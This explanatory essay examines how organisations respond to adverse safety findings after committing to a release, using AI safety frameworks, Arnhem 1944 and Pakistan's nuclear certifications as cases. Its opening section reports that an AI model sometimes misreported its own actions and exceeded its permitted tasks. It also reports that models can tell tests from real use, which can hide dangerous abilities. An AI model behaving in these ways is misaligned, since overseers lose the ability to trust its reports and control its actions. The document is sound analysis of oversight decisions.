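# How organisations handle adverse dangerous-capability findings after release commitments are made

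## What the decision involves: a finding, a commitment and someone who can stop the release

Organisations often commit to a launch, a delivery or an attack before they have finished finding out whether it is safe. In January 1986, engineers at the firm that made the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets argued against launching it. NASA launched it the next day, and all seven people aboard died. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, an AI model it had planned to release in October, because the model had fallen short in internal safety tests (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). Both decisions involved a finding, a plan that the finding threatened, and someone with the power to call off the plan.

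### Findings, thresholds and safeguards

An adverse finding is a test result or an intelligence report that counts against going ahead as planned. Examples include aerial photographs of tanks near a landing zone and a simulator session in which a pilot reacts too slowly. Such findings raise the probability of harm, usually by an amount that competent people dispute, but seldom prove that anyone will be harmed.

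AI companies get many of their adverse findings from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computers or helping a novice make a biological weapon. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) pairs these with alignment evaluations, which test whether a system tends to use its abilities harmfully. A company may be able to tolerate a dangerous ability if it can control who uses it, but a system that misreports its own actions is a problem even when the user is honest. GPT-6.1 Astra had the second kind of problem. According to Rai, the model sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform.

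To measure a capability properly, testers try to draw out everything the system can do. They use a version that rarely refuses requests and give it good tools, since a determined attacker would do the same. Even so, the result is a lower bound, because a failure may only mean that the testers ran out of time or ideas. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A promised release date can therefore do harm before there is any finding, by cutting the testing short.

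A threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a company has said it will take a particular step. A few thresholds are numerical. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI systems, quotes one from Elon Musk's company xAI, under which a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Most are verbal and depend on whether a model gives "meaningful" or "significant" help to someone building a weapon. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with aviation and nuclear power, where explicit numerical limits on risk are usual. Verbal thresholds are easier to write before anyone knows how to measure the danger, but they are also easier to dispute when a result is close to the threshold.

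Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capability without removing the capability. A company can train a model to refuse certain requests, monitor what users do with it, or sell it only to customers it has checked. A safety framework is a company's published policy linking thresholds to the safeguards and decisions they require, mostly in the form "if a model can do this, then we will do that". METR counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. Nine of the policies included conditions under which the company would halt a deployment.

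### Four kinds of commitment

A release commitment is a hard-to-reverse promise, public or internal, to launch, deliver, attack or hold a negotiating position. How hard it is to reverse depends a good deal on who it was made to.

| Commitment | Who holds the promise | What reversal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Public date | Customers, investors, anyone who has planned around the date | Reputation, share price, sales that go to a rival |
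| Contract | A named customer or partner | Penalties, refunds, lawsuits |
| Internal schedule | Other teams and their managers | Idle people and machines, later projects pushed back |
| Negotiating position | Allies, opponents, a legislature | Credibility in later talks, sometimes the deal or the alliance |

Someone can often look up the cost of breaking a contract. People have to guess the damage to a reputation or an alliance, and they are often the same people who made the promise, which gives them a reason to guess high. Most large launches also involve several of these commitments, so a missed internal deadline can lead to a broken contract a month later.

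In a footnote, Shevlane and colleagues advise AI developers not to make firm promises to customers or investors that a certain model will appear on a certain date, or at least to keep the option of switching to a smaller or less risky version. They also suggest having other useful work ready for the computers if a training run has to stop. Both precautions make it easier to change plans later.

### Five responses

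An organisation that receives an adverse finding after committing to a release can *hold*, which means stopping or delaying the release until something changes. In the extreme case, it cancels the release.

The organisation can *release with safeguards*, keeping to the planned date, or close to it, but changing what it releases. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies did this in 2025, after pre-release testing could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. To judge whether such a release is sensible, a company needs to test the model both without the safeguards and with them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) sets out what each combination of results implies. If the model has no dangerous capability without safeguards and reliably refuses dangerous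 requests with them, the company can probably let anyone download it. If the model is harmless without safeguards but refuses poorly with them, release may still be safe, though the refusals need work before a stronger model arrives. A dangerous model that refuses reliably may be fit for use through a service the company controls, but not for download, because a user with a copy can remove the refusals. If a dangerous model refuses poorly, the company should not release it in any form until the safeguards improve.

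Or the organisation can *reinterpret the threshold*, keeping it in name while narrowing its meaning so that the finding no longer crosses it. This is hard to distinguish from honest revision. Under Meta's framework, as METR quotes it, the company pauses development when a model appears to make a catastrophic scenario possible, then investigates whether other barriers to the catastrophe remain. If they do, Meta updates the framework and runs the assessment again. That may be sound, since the first version of any threshold will contain mistakes, but the company is also rewriting the test when it most wants a different answer. The way to tell the two apart is to check whether the new meaning rests on evidence that would have persuaded people before the result came in.

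Decision-makers *discount* a finding when they give it less weight than they would have given the same evidence before the commitment. Going ahead does not by itself mean they have discounted it. For example, a commander who gives a report its full weight and still judges the attack worth the risk has not discounted the report, even if the attack fails.

The remaining response is to *conceal* the finding from someone entitled to it, such as a regulator, a customer or the official who can stop the release. Concealment often accompanies one of the other four responses. For example, an organisation may privately discount a finding and then not mention it to the regulator.

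### When holding is worth the cost

Some of these choices can be put in numbers. Let p be the probability that release as planned causes serious harm, L the loss if it does, and D the cost of delay. Assume for now that the delay removes the danger entirely. Releasing then costs p × L on average and holding costs D, so holding is worthwhile when

p × L > D, or equivalently p > D / L.

Meteorologists use the same comparison to decide whether a forecast justifies a precaution, and Judge Learned Hand put a version of it into American negligence law in 1947. Once an organisation has committed to a release, holding it also incurs the cost of reversing that commitment, C. The total cost of holding becomes D + C, so the probability needed to justify it rises from D / L to (D + C) / L.

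Suppose a harmful release would cause a loss of $2 billion and a delay would cost $40 million. Before the company makes any commitment, holding the release makes sense if the probability of harm is above 2%. If the company then signs contracts that would cost $60 million to break, that threshold rises to 5%. If test results then imply a 3% probability of harm, the expected loss from release is $60 million. This is more than the $40 million cost of holding before the contracts, but less than the $100 million cost after them. The contracts therefore change the decision, even though the evidence is the same and nobody has misjudged anything.

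Bias affects the decision by changing the estimate of p. If the testers' best estimate is 8%, the expected loss is $160 million, well above the $100 million cost of holding, and the company should hold despite its contracts. But the managers, with the contracts in mind, go over the test conditions until they have talked themselves down to 4%. The expected loss is then $80 million, so they release. Their arithmetic is correct, but on the testers' figures releasing is $60 million worse than holding. An outsider would see no difference between this and the 3% case, since both end in a release by people who say they weighed the risks. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the estimate fell after the promise, and whether any new evidence lowered it.

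C includes only the future costs of reversal. It excludes money already spent on development, because that money is gone whatever the decision. People tend to count it anyway, and experimenters have studied the resulting habit of continuing or adding to a failing investment, which is called escalation of commitment.

There is a more serious objection to calling the effect of C rational, which is that D and C fall on the organisation while much of L may fall on strangers. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure: many potential harms from AI affect third parties, so companies have too little reason to prevent them. In the example, a company that expected to bear only a tenth of the $2 billion would weigh $100 million against $200 million, and would hold only if the probability of harm were above 50%. The rule gives an answer worth having only if L includes everyone's losses.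 (Even then C is partly the organisation's own doing, since it could have promised less.)

The rule also explains why release with safeguards is so attractive. If the probability of harm is 8%, as estimated earlier, and safeguards costing $30 million would cut it to 2% and be ready by the promised date, the total expected cost is $70 million: $30 million for the safeguards plus $40 million in expected harm. That is less than the $100 million cost of holding the release or the $160 million expected cost of releasing without safeguards. If the safeguards only cut the probability to 6%, the total is $150 million and the company should hold. The decision therefore depends heavily on how well the safeguards have been tested, often in the last weeks before the promised date.

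### Burden of proof

Testers can rarely put a single number on p. Suppose they can only place it between 1% and 10%, and the threshold for holding the release is 5%. The decision then depends on the burden of proof. An organisation that requires proof of safety before releasing would wait, while one that requires proof of danger before holding would release on the same evidence.

Small differences in a policy's wording can determine whether an unclear test result counts for or against a model. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, as quoted by METR, routine testing is meant to establish that a model is far enough below the thresholds for the company to be confident in its existing protections, so an unclear result counts against the model. Amazon's policy requires extra safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold, so an unclear result counts in the model's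 favour. Once a model has crossed a threshold, though, Amazon also puts the burden on showing safety, and promises not to deploy the model until it has adequate safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies the stricter rule to every model it covers, and a company that signs may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

A company that applies the stricter rule and waits for certainty will never release anything, because no test can show that a system is harmless. In the cases, the important question is whether the organisation kept the same rule. An organisation has changed its standard without announcing it if it normally demands proof of safety but asks its engineers for proof of danger when a release date is close.

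### Hold authority

Hold authority is the power to stop or delay a release. The people who make the finding can usually only advise against release. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, a safety group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that the committee can also require safeguards and halt a release, and that its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court to two formal requests for a delay.

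An organisation chart does not reliably show who can stop a release. A board's power to halt a launch is no use if the board never hears of the finding, or hears of it only an hour beforehand. An engineer with no formal veto may still be able to block a launch that needs their signature. Rank also matters, because the person with the power to stop a release is often the one who promised it, and so has something personal to lose by reversing course.

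### What the record leaves out

The cases of this kind that we know about are not a fair sample. If a thousand launches each had an adverse finding on file and a true 3% chance of disaster, and all of them went ahead, about thirty would end in disaster. Investigators would find an ignored warning in all thirty. Nobody would investigate the other 970, where managers overrode the same sort of warning and nothing happened. A reader of the thirty inquiries would conclude that warnings are nearly always right, even though only about 3% of them were followed by disaster.

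When an organisation holds a release, nobody learns whether the release would have caused harm. OpenAI's decision to hold GPT-6.1 Astra may have prevented something serious, or it may only have lost the company a product.

Hindsight distorts the cases that do get a full investigation. After a disaster everyone knows which memo mattered, but at the time it was one of dozens, some of them alarming and wrong, and its author may have expressed doubts that later accounts leave out. Hindsight also distorts successes. A reckless launch with an 8% chance of disaster still turns out well 92 times in 100, and people then remember it as good judgement. The best protection is to read the finding in its original words, including its authors' doubts, and to look at the outcome last.

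Five questions, asked in that order, make the cases comparable:

1. What had the organisation committed itself to, and what would reversal have cost?
2. What did the finding say, and how certain was it?
3. Who held the finding, and who could stop the release?
4. What did the organisation decide?
5. What did later evidence show?

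## Arnhem, September 1944: reports of German armour after the airborne landing was ordered

Operation Market Garden was an Allied attempt to cross the Rhine in September 1944, before the German army could recover from its defeat in France. Two American airborne divisions and one British were to land in the occupied Netherlands and seize the bridges along a single road. British tanks were then to drive about 64 miles up that road to Arnhem, where the last bridge crossed the Lower Rhine. Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery, who commanded the 21st Army Group, presented the plan to the Supreme Commander, Dwight Eisenhower, on 10 September, and Eisenhower approved it the same day. The landings began on 17 September, and nine days later the Germans had nearly destroyed the British division at Arnhem.

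An intelligence officer is often said to have lost his job for showing his general photographs of German tanks near the landing zones. Much of that story is true, but the tanks probably belonged to a different unit from the one he feared, and the general had known for days that German armour might be there.

### An airborne army waiting for an operation

The Allies had spent weeks looking for a way to use their airborne troops. In *Operation MARKET-GARDEN*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, MacDonald (1963) counts eighteen plans, three of which came close to launch. In most cases ground troops were about to overrun the objective before the paratroopers could take off. Senior American generals in Washington wanted to see what a large airborne attack deep in enemy territory could achieve. Eisenhower let others choose the operation but, according to *Fighting in the North* (Pogue,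 1954), insisted that they use the airborne troops.

Lieutenant General Frederick Browning, who was to lead the landing, had not yet commanded troops in battle in this war and badly wanted to. Even so, he had objected to an earlier operation on 3 September, offering his resignation because the plan left too little time to prepare. He soon withdrew the letter.

Comet, the last plan before Market Garden, would have sent one British division and a Polish brigade to take the river crossings up to Arnhem. Montgomery chose it on 4 September, postponed it several times, and dropped it on the 10th in favour of the larger plan. Pogue cites bad weather and stiffening German resistance as the reasons. The first reports of armour at Arnhem arrived while the Allies were preparing Comet, and helped turn it into Market Garden.

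### What the Allies knew, from 5 to 14 September

*Arnhem* (Ritchie, 2024), a study for the Royal Air Force's Air Historical Branch, gives the fullest account of the evidence, beginning with German radio messages. On 5 September British codebreakers read an order sending parts of two armoured divisions, the 9th and 10th SS Panzer, to rest and refit in an area that included Arnhem. A message they read the next day placed the 9th at Arnhem itself, along with the headquarters of II SS Panzer Corps, to which both divisions belonged. The corps had escaped from Normandy with few of its tanks.

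The messages proved that a German commander had given the order, but not that the divisions had carried it out, and in such a chaotic retreat they might not have. Few people could see the decrypts, but the airborne troops received a disguised version credited to prisoners and other sources. Browning told senior officers of the 1st Airborne Division about it on 7 September, and that day the division's intelligence staff reported a broken panzer division north of Arnhem with perhaps 50 tanks. Brigadier Gerald Lathbury, whose brigade was to take the Arnhem bridge, recalled in 1954 that Browning had mentioned the corps at that first briefing and that nobody had raised it at later ones. "I certainly never considered it in my plan," he wrote.

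General Miles Dempsey, whose Second Army would make the advance by road, took the news more seriously. He wrote in his diary on 9 September that the Germans seemed determined to hold Arnhem and Nijmegen, and he proposed crossing the Rhine further south, at Wesel. Montgomery, supported by the British Chiefs of Staff, refused. The Chiefs hoped that an advance through Arnhem would cut off the sites from which the Germans had just begun firing V-2 rockets at London. Montgomery and Dempsey agreed instead to enlarge the airborne force from one division to three.

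Adding two divisions was a real safeguard, because the one division that would have had to take the bridges over three rivers under Comet could now concentrate on Arnhem. But both added divisions were to land further south, so there would be no extra division where the panzer corps was thought to be.

One Dutch resistance network had already noted SS and regular troops moving into barracks and schools around Arnhem. Between 11 and 13 September, others reported the arrival of parts of the 9th SS Panzer Division and named a barracks. On the 14th, a report to MI6, the British secret service, gave specific locations just north-east of the town. These reports gave troop locations, which the decrypts could not, but British officers were wary of them. *The Battle of Arnhem* (Leslie C., 2019), a CIA officer's review of Antony Beevor's history of the battle, explains that the British believed German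 agents had penetrated the resistance.

On the morning of 12 September, a Spitfire flying over the woods a few miles north of Arnhem photographed tanks and other armoured vehicles parked beside a track. The corps intelligence officer, Major Brian Urquhart, showed such pictures to Browning, and Tony Hibbert, a brigade staff officer, remembered Urquhart showing them to him too. The Spitfire's photographs established that there were tanks in the woods that morning, but not whose they were.

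As this evidence accumulated, the official estimate became more favourable. Lieutenant Colonel Anthony Tasker, head of intelligence for the whole airborne army, visited the headquarters in Belgium on 12 September and reported "no direct evidence" of much at Arnhem and Nijmegen beyond anti-aircraft guns. On the 13th, a summary circulating in the 1st Airborne Division still allowed for some 10,000 troops north of Arnhem, possibly including "a battle-scarred Pz Div or two". The next day the division's staff wrote that they could now be more optimistic. They reasoned that the Germans were so desperately short of men that every soldier fit to fight must already be at the front, 70 miles to the south.

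Some new evidence supported the change. The Allies had identified many German units in the front line, and after 6 September they intercepted no further signals placing the panzer corps at Arnhem. This gave them reason to expect that the town would be empty, but the Dutch were reporting that it was not. By asking for direct evidence of danger, the headquarters had also put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to delay.

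Showing that the commitment caused the optimism is harder. Montgomery's intelligence chief, Brigadier Bill Williams, seems to have doubted the importance of the panzer corps from the start, so he left no earlier, more worried estimate to compare with his later one. Second Army provides better evidence, because its commander, Miles Dempsey, was alarmed on 9 September and its staff were playing down the danger by the 12th. But Dempsey may simply have thought that three divisions were enough.

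### Urquhart and Browning

Urquhart, then 25, had disliked the plan even before he heard about the tanks. In a 1987 essay for The New York Review of Books, he recalled thinking it strategically unsound because it required a long advance over canals and causeways, and lightly armed men would have to hold out until the column arrived. His fellow officers called the operation "the party", and he felt they had begun to see him as a spoilsport.

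By Urquhart's account, he noticed the two SS divisions mentioned in one of Montgomery's intelligence summaries around 10 September and told Browning and Browning's chief of operations. They replied that the reports were probably wrong and that refitting troops would not be able to fight much anyway. He then asked for photographs. When he brought them in, Browning treated him, he wrote, like "a nervous child suffering from a nightmare". Later that day the corps's chief doctor told him he was suffering from nervous strain and exhaustion, and ordered him to take sick leave. When Urquhart asked what would happen if he refused, the doctor said he would be arrested and court-martialled. He handed over to his deputy at 5 p.m. on 15 September, two days before the landing.

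Urquhart described himself as sleepless, obsessed with the operation and sometimes wishing that his jeep would crash, so a doctor acting in good faith could well have judged him ill and sent him home. He also wrote that Browning was naturally kind, and that blaming the plan on Browning's ambition had done him "a grave injustice". Removing Urquhart did not hide the finding, since Browning had passed on the news of the panzer corps himself, but it did remove the officer who was pressing hardest for someone to act on it. Anyone thinking of repeating the warning could also see what had happened to him. Urquhart had been bringing bad news for weeks, and experiments have since found that people tend to dislike those who bring it.

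When the battle went wrong, the War Office called him back. He supposed it looked odd for the corps's chief intelligence officer to be on sick leave. He asked for a transfer soon afterwards, and Browning, in a friendly letter, suggested that they keep their disagreements private.

### Bedell Smith and Montgomery

A warning from a much more senior officer also failed to change the plan. At Eisenhower's headquarters, the head of intelligence, Major General Kenneth Strong, concluded from the Dutch reports that both SS divisions had gone to the Netherlands to refit. Eisenhower's chief of staff, Lieutenant General Walter Bedell Smith, thought the Allies needed a second airborne division at Arnhem. With Eisenhower's permission, he proposed to Montgomery either adding a division there or moving one of the American divisions up from the south. According to MacDonald, Bedell Smith recalled after the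 war that Montgomery "ridiculed the idea" and "waved my objections airily aside".

Montgomery had already enlarged the force once because of the German threat, and Ritchie writes that Montgomery would not accept that it needed anything more. An organisation can thus treat a safeguard it adopted in response to one report as a reason to dismiss the next, even if that one is more specific.

Eisenhower had the authority to hold the operation but did not use it. He let his chief of staff argue the case and left the decision to the army group commander who had proposed the plan, as was normal for a supreme commander.

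### What changing the plan would have required

Either of Bedell Smith's changes would have been difficult in the time left. The Allies' transport aircraft could carry only about half the troops of the three divisions at once, and the air commanders had decided on one flight a day so that crews could rest and mechanics could repair the planes. Sending extra men to Arnhem on the first day would have meant sending fewer somewhere else. Moving an American division north would have left part of the road uncovered, and failure at any one bridge could stop the tanks. The staffs would also have needed new landing zones, routes and orders. The war diary of the division's signallers, published by Pegasus Archive, records their own order for the operation on 12 September and a briefing for all ranks at 6 p.m. on the 16th.

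Postponement would have been simpler, since the same troops had seen one operation after another called off at short notice. The military objection was that the plan depended on German disorganisation, which was lessening by the day. Pogue also records that Montgomery complained on 11 September that he could not attack before the 26th for lack of supplies. Eisenhower sent Bedell Smith to promise him 1,000 tons a day, and Montgomery then settled on the 17th. To find the trucks, Eisenhower's headquarters stripped three newly arrived American divisions of most of their vehicles. Montgomery had been arguing for weeks that the main Allied effort should go to his northern front, and asking for more time after obtaining extra supplies for it would have weakened his argument.

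These drawbacks were real, and they make the decision to go ahead easier to defend than the positions of the panzer divisions alone would suggest, but they do not explain why the estimate of German strength fell.

### Whose tanks were in the photographs

For decades nobody could find the pictures. In 2014 a photograph from the Spitfire flight of 12 September turned up in a collection at Wageningen University in the Netherlands, which had received the prints after the war. After the university put the collection online, researchers could enlarge the images enough to examine individual vehicles.

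Ritchie identified Panzer IIIs and early Panzer IVs, both with short-barrelled guns. By September 1944 the Germans had withdrawn the Panzer III from front-line service, and nearly all their front-line Panzer IVs had long guns. No record shows that II SS Panzer Corps had such old tanks at Arnhem. A training regiment of the Luftwaffe's Hermann Göring armoured division did have them, and it had long used the area for exercises. The regiment received orders on 11 September to move south to Eindhoven, according to its commander's diary. The parking place was empty when another aircraft passed over late in the afternoon of the 12th. On the 17th American paratroopers met the same mixture of old tanks near the village of Son, about 40 miles to the south. Allied fighter-bombers attacked the tanks there, and the crews fled.

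The identification is probable. The surviving prints are less sharp than the negatives available in 1944, and Ritchie matched the tanks to the regiment by their type, the place and the dates, not by any markings on the vehicles. Still, the dates fit closely, and no other known unit fits as well.

Ritchie also doubts parts of Urquhart's account. Urquhart remembered specially ordering low-level pictures, but the squadron took low-level pictures only of fixed targets such as bridges, and its records show no low-level flight over tanks. He had probably seen enlargements from the high-altitude film. *Operation Market Garden at 80*, an article by NCAP, Britain's archive of aerial photographs, describes pictures of the bridges taken for Comet on 6 September, and he may also have confused the enlargements with these. In a 1967 interview he said only that he had received the photographs, and the story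 that he arranged the flight himself came later.

The discovery greatly weakens the claim that Browning ignored decisive proof. A few old tanks on a tank-training ground would have been ordinary whether or not two SS divisions were nearby, so the photograph should have changed an analyst's estimate only a little. An experienced interpreter who recognised the models might well have concluded they belonged to a second-line unit. Someone who already knew of the decrypts and the Dutch reports could also reasonably have taken the pictures as confirmation. Urquhart did, and he was right about the danger, although these tanks were not part of it.

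### The case that remains against the commanders

Max Hastings, reviewing Beevor's book in The New York Review of Books, replies that the photographs were redundant because the decrypts had already revealed "indisputably" that the armour was close. His main point holds despite Ritchie's findings, since the commanders did not need a photograph to know about II SS Panzer Corps. But "indisputably" is too strong, because the decrypts revealed orders, and orders changed. MacDonald records that on 9 September the German commander, Field Marshal Walter Model, ordered the 10th SS Panzer Division to continue into Germany and the 9th to prepare to move towards Aachen. Only small parts of either division had left by the 17th. If they had moved faster, Williams's scepticism would have looked like good judgement.

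The better criticism is that the commanders misjudged what the corps could do. Montgomery admitted in his memoirs that he had known it was refitting near Arnhem but had wrongly supposed that it could not fight effectively. The corps had lost nearly all its tanks but kept experienced officers, armoured cars, half-tracks and plenty of small arms. Before the Normandy landings it had also trained intensively to fight airborne troops. Both the optimists and the pessimists measured the threat by counting tanks, which was a poor way to do it.

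Aerial photographs also showed the German Fifteenth Army escaping by ferry across the Scheldt estuary. Ritchie finds that this had no effect on the plan, although at least three of the army's divisions later fought against Market Garden. Leslie C. reports that Beevor calls the operation "a very bad plan right from the start" and attributes the dismissal of the panzer corps to wishful thinking. The planners did not consult Dutch commander-in-chief Prince Bernhard's staff, who knew the ground. Candidates in the Dutch staff college exams failed at once if they proposed advancing from Nijmegen straight up the main road to Arnhem, as the British intended to do.

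Philip Bradley, an American air force officer, makes a more modest criticism in a 2001 study quoted in Arnhemjim (2011). He concluded that accurate intelligence was available, and that the disagreement between the summaries was itself a reason to investigate further and be more cautious. This criticism is the least open to the charge of hindsight because it relies only on what the commanders could have known at the time.

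### How much the armour mattered

According to Urquhart, of the 1st Airborne Division's 10,005 men, 2,163 got back across the river, 1,200 died, and 6,642 were missing, wounded or captured. Hastings puts the toll at about 1,500 dead and 6,000 captured.

Few of these men were lost to tanks that were near Arnhem when they landed. Hardly any tanks were there on 17 September, and German armour appeared in force only on the 19th, most of it from Germany or other fronts. The airborne division had expected some armour and had brought anti-tank guns. Its paratroopers wrecked the 9th SS Panzer Division's reconnaissance battalion when it tried to rush the bridge. The soldiers of the SS corps did far more harm than its vehicles. German officers used them as the trained core of a force, filled out with clerks, trainees and retreating stragglers, that was large enough to surround the airborne division.

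The choice of landing zones gave the Germans time to respond. The British landed six to eight miles from the Arnhem bridge because the air commanders feared the anti-aircraft guns and the planners judged the fields south of the river too wet and too cut up by ditches for gliders. Ritchie thinks they had no real alternative, while Hastings treats the distance as a fundamental error. By Hastings's timings, the first parachutes opened at 1.40 in the afternoon and the first troops reached the bridge at eight. An hour earlier, SS reinforcements had driven south across it to Nijmegen, where only eighteen Germans had been guarding the bridge when the landings began. The Americans and the British tanks did not take the Nijmegen bridge until 20 September.

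The landings also took place in stages. Fog in England delayed the second day's flight by five hours, according to the RAF Museum's *The Royal Air Force and Operation Market Garden*. The radios worked so badly that Browning's headquarters had no clear idea of the division's situation until the 20th. The division had failed to capture its supply drop zone and could not tell the air force to use another, so most of the food and ammunition went to the Germans.

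The relief column was supposed to reach Arnhem within about three days. It had one road, which the Germans cut repeatedly, and the troops holding the north end of the Arnhem bridge surrendered on 21 September, when the tanks were still several miles away. The airborne division's commander, General Roy Urquhart (no relation of the intelligence officer), blamed the column for some of the delay. The Spectator (1962) quotes his complaint of "casualness and lack of urgency". The 10th SS Panzer Division also caused some of the delay by defending the crossing at Nijmegen.

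Bedell Smith's second division would have given the British more men at Arnhem, but it would have had the same choice of landing grounds and depended on the same road. It might have held the bridge for longer. It is uncertain whether that would have been long enough, because even the most pessimistic Allied reports did not predict how quickly the Germans would gather their forces, and Ritchie thinks this speed probably did more than anything else to decide the battle.

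## Pakistan's nuclear programme, 1985 to 1990: a legal threshold and a president who had to certify

In 1985 the United States was giving Pakistan billions of dollars in aid while Pakistan worked in secret on a nuclear weapon. That year Congress passed a law that would stop most of the aid unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear weapon. Montgomery had no such rule for how much German armour at Arnhem was too much. Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush signed five certifications between November 1985 and October 1989, as the intelligence grew steadily more worrying, but Bush did not sign a sixth in October 1990.

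### The bargain with Pakistan

President Jimmy Carter suspended aid to Pakistan in 1979, after his administration discovered that the country was building a uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the route for American aid to the Afghan resistance. Declassified papers in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* show that in January 1980 Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being and concentrate on strengthening Pakistan.

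Reagan enlarged the bargain, giving Pakistan a $3.2 billion programme of military and economic aid in 1982 and promising another $4 billion for 1988 to 1993. By then Pakistan was the third-largest recipient of American aid, after Israel and Egypt, according to *Pakistan After Reagan* (1988), an article from the Middle East research group MERIP. The administration also agreed to sell it F-16 fighter-bombers. In return, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler, kept supplies moving to the resistance in Afghanistan, at some risk from the Soviet army there.

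Breaking the bargain would therefore have damaged the American position in Afghanistan. In a CIA assessment from September 1985, published in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015), analysts thought that if Washington cut aid over the nuclear programme, Zia would reduce his support for the resistance and work harder on the bomb. They thought a cut-off might even bring him down.

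### Symington, Solarz and Pressler

Carter had applied the Symington amendment of 1976, which barred aid to countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that began enriching uranium for weapons. Reagan persuaded Congress to waive it for Pakistan until September 1987, on condition that aid would stop if Pakistan tested a weapon.

The Solarz amendment of 1985 grew out of a smuggling case. In 1984 customs agents in Houston arrested a Pakistani, Nazir Ahmed Vaid, who was trying to take home krytrons, fast switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. Vaid got off with deportation. An official at the US arms control agency later conceded that the State Department might have been reluctant to push the case for fear of upsetting Pakistan. Representative Stephen Solarz's amendment ended aid to any country without nuclear weapons that tried to smuggle such goods out of the United States, once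 the president determined that the goods were for a bomb. The president could waive the penalty for national security reasons.

The Pressler amendment, also passed in 1985, named only Pakistan. It required the president to certify each year that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that American aid "will reduce significantly the risk" of its possessing one, as Bruggink quotes it in *Barlow v. United States*. The amendment had no waiver clause. If the president did not certify both points, the aid stopped, so the burden of proof lay on whoever wanted to continue the aid.

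The Senate Foreign Relations Committee adopted a stricter draft on 28 March 1984, according to a nuclear historian at the University of Lahore writing in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn in 2017. That draft would also have required the president to certify that Pakistan was neither developing nor acquiring a nuclear device. Six days later the committee voted nine to eight to replace it with the version that became law.

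No president could honestly have certified Pakistan under the stricter test. A 1983 government assessment, quoted in *Pakistan and the F-16's* by the amendment's sponsor, Pressler (1995), found "unambiguous evidence" that Pakistan was pursuing a weapons programme. By August 1984 the State Department had "extensive and convincing intelligence" that Pakistan was perfecting a design, making components and acquiring nuclear material, according to a report quoted in Dawn's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option*. The White House backed a threshold that it believed Pakistan had not yet crossed instead of the stricter one, which it knew Pakistan had crossed.

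### The 5 per cent pledge

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for a bomb. The level of enrichment at Kahuta was therefore good evidence of the plant's purpose.

Reagan had also set Zia limits separate from the laws. In December 1982 he listed steps that Pakistan must not take, including assembling or testing a device. In 1984 Zia told the American ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5 per cent. Reagan wrote to Zia that September that going higher "would have the same significance" as the listed steps.

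Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had urged Reagan to write plainly that aid would end. He warned that if the language were vaguer, Zia might expect aid to continue even if he began to stockpile weapons. Reagan's letter contained no explicit threat. Zia's reply in November did not mention the 5 per cent limit, and four months later the administration notified Congress that it would supply Pakistan with 500 Sidewinder missiles.

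In June 1986 Adelman wrote to the White House that Zia "has lied to us again" and that Pakistan was enriching uranium far enough to make one or more devices. Pakistan's prime minister, Mohammad Khan Junejo, visited Washington the next month and reaffirmed the pledge to the press. The most direct confrontation came in Islamabad in August 1987, when Michael Armacost, the under secretary of state for political affairs, told Zia that, according to American information, Kahuta had achieved enrichment above 90 per cent. According to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013), Zia laughed this off, then said that the Americans "will have to accept my word".

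Reagan had not specified how he would respond if Pakistan broke the 5 per cent enrichment limit, so nothing followed when it did. In January 1988 the White House (1988) defended further aid by citing "crucial nonproliferation criteria which Pakistan continues to honor". Its statement did not mention enrichment. Officials left the limit out of the criteria they called crucial rather than reinterpreting it.

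### Evidence and certifications, year by year

The certificates hardly changed. Reagan (1987), in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, certified both points that the Pressler amendment required in a single sentence, and Bush (1989) repeated that sentence word for word in a memorandum of the same title.

| Year | Evidence | Certification | Source of the evidence |
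|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | In December the Defense Intelligence Agency tries to confirm a source's claim that Pakistan produced an atomic weapon in October | 25 November | Wilson Center |
| 1986 | The State Department estimates that Kahuta, at full capacity, could supply several devices a year, but judges that Pakistan has none | 27 October | Wilson Center |
| 1987 | Armacost tells Zia that enrichment has passed 90 per cent | 17 December | National Security Archive |
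| 1988 | Government sources tell The New York Times that Pakistan has enough highly enriched uranium for four to six bombs | 18 November | Pressler |
| 1989 | The CIA's director tells a Senate committee that Pakistan is clearly "engaged in developing a nuclear capability" | 5 October | Pressler |
| 1990 | Pakistan machines six nuclear warheads in July, according to a senator speaking the following year | None | Pressler |

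This evidence is uneven. Officials' papers from 1986 and 1987 support the central point, that Pakistan was making uranium fit for a bomb. But the agency had not confirmed the 1985 report, which reached Washington after that year's certification. Pressler compiled his list to defend his own law, and took much of it from newspapers. None of the entries before 1990 records an American agency concluding that Pakistan had a finished weapon, and the first half of the certificate covered only possession.

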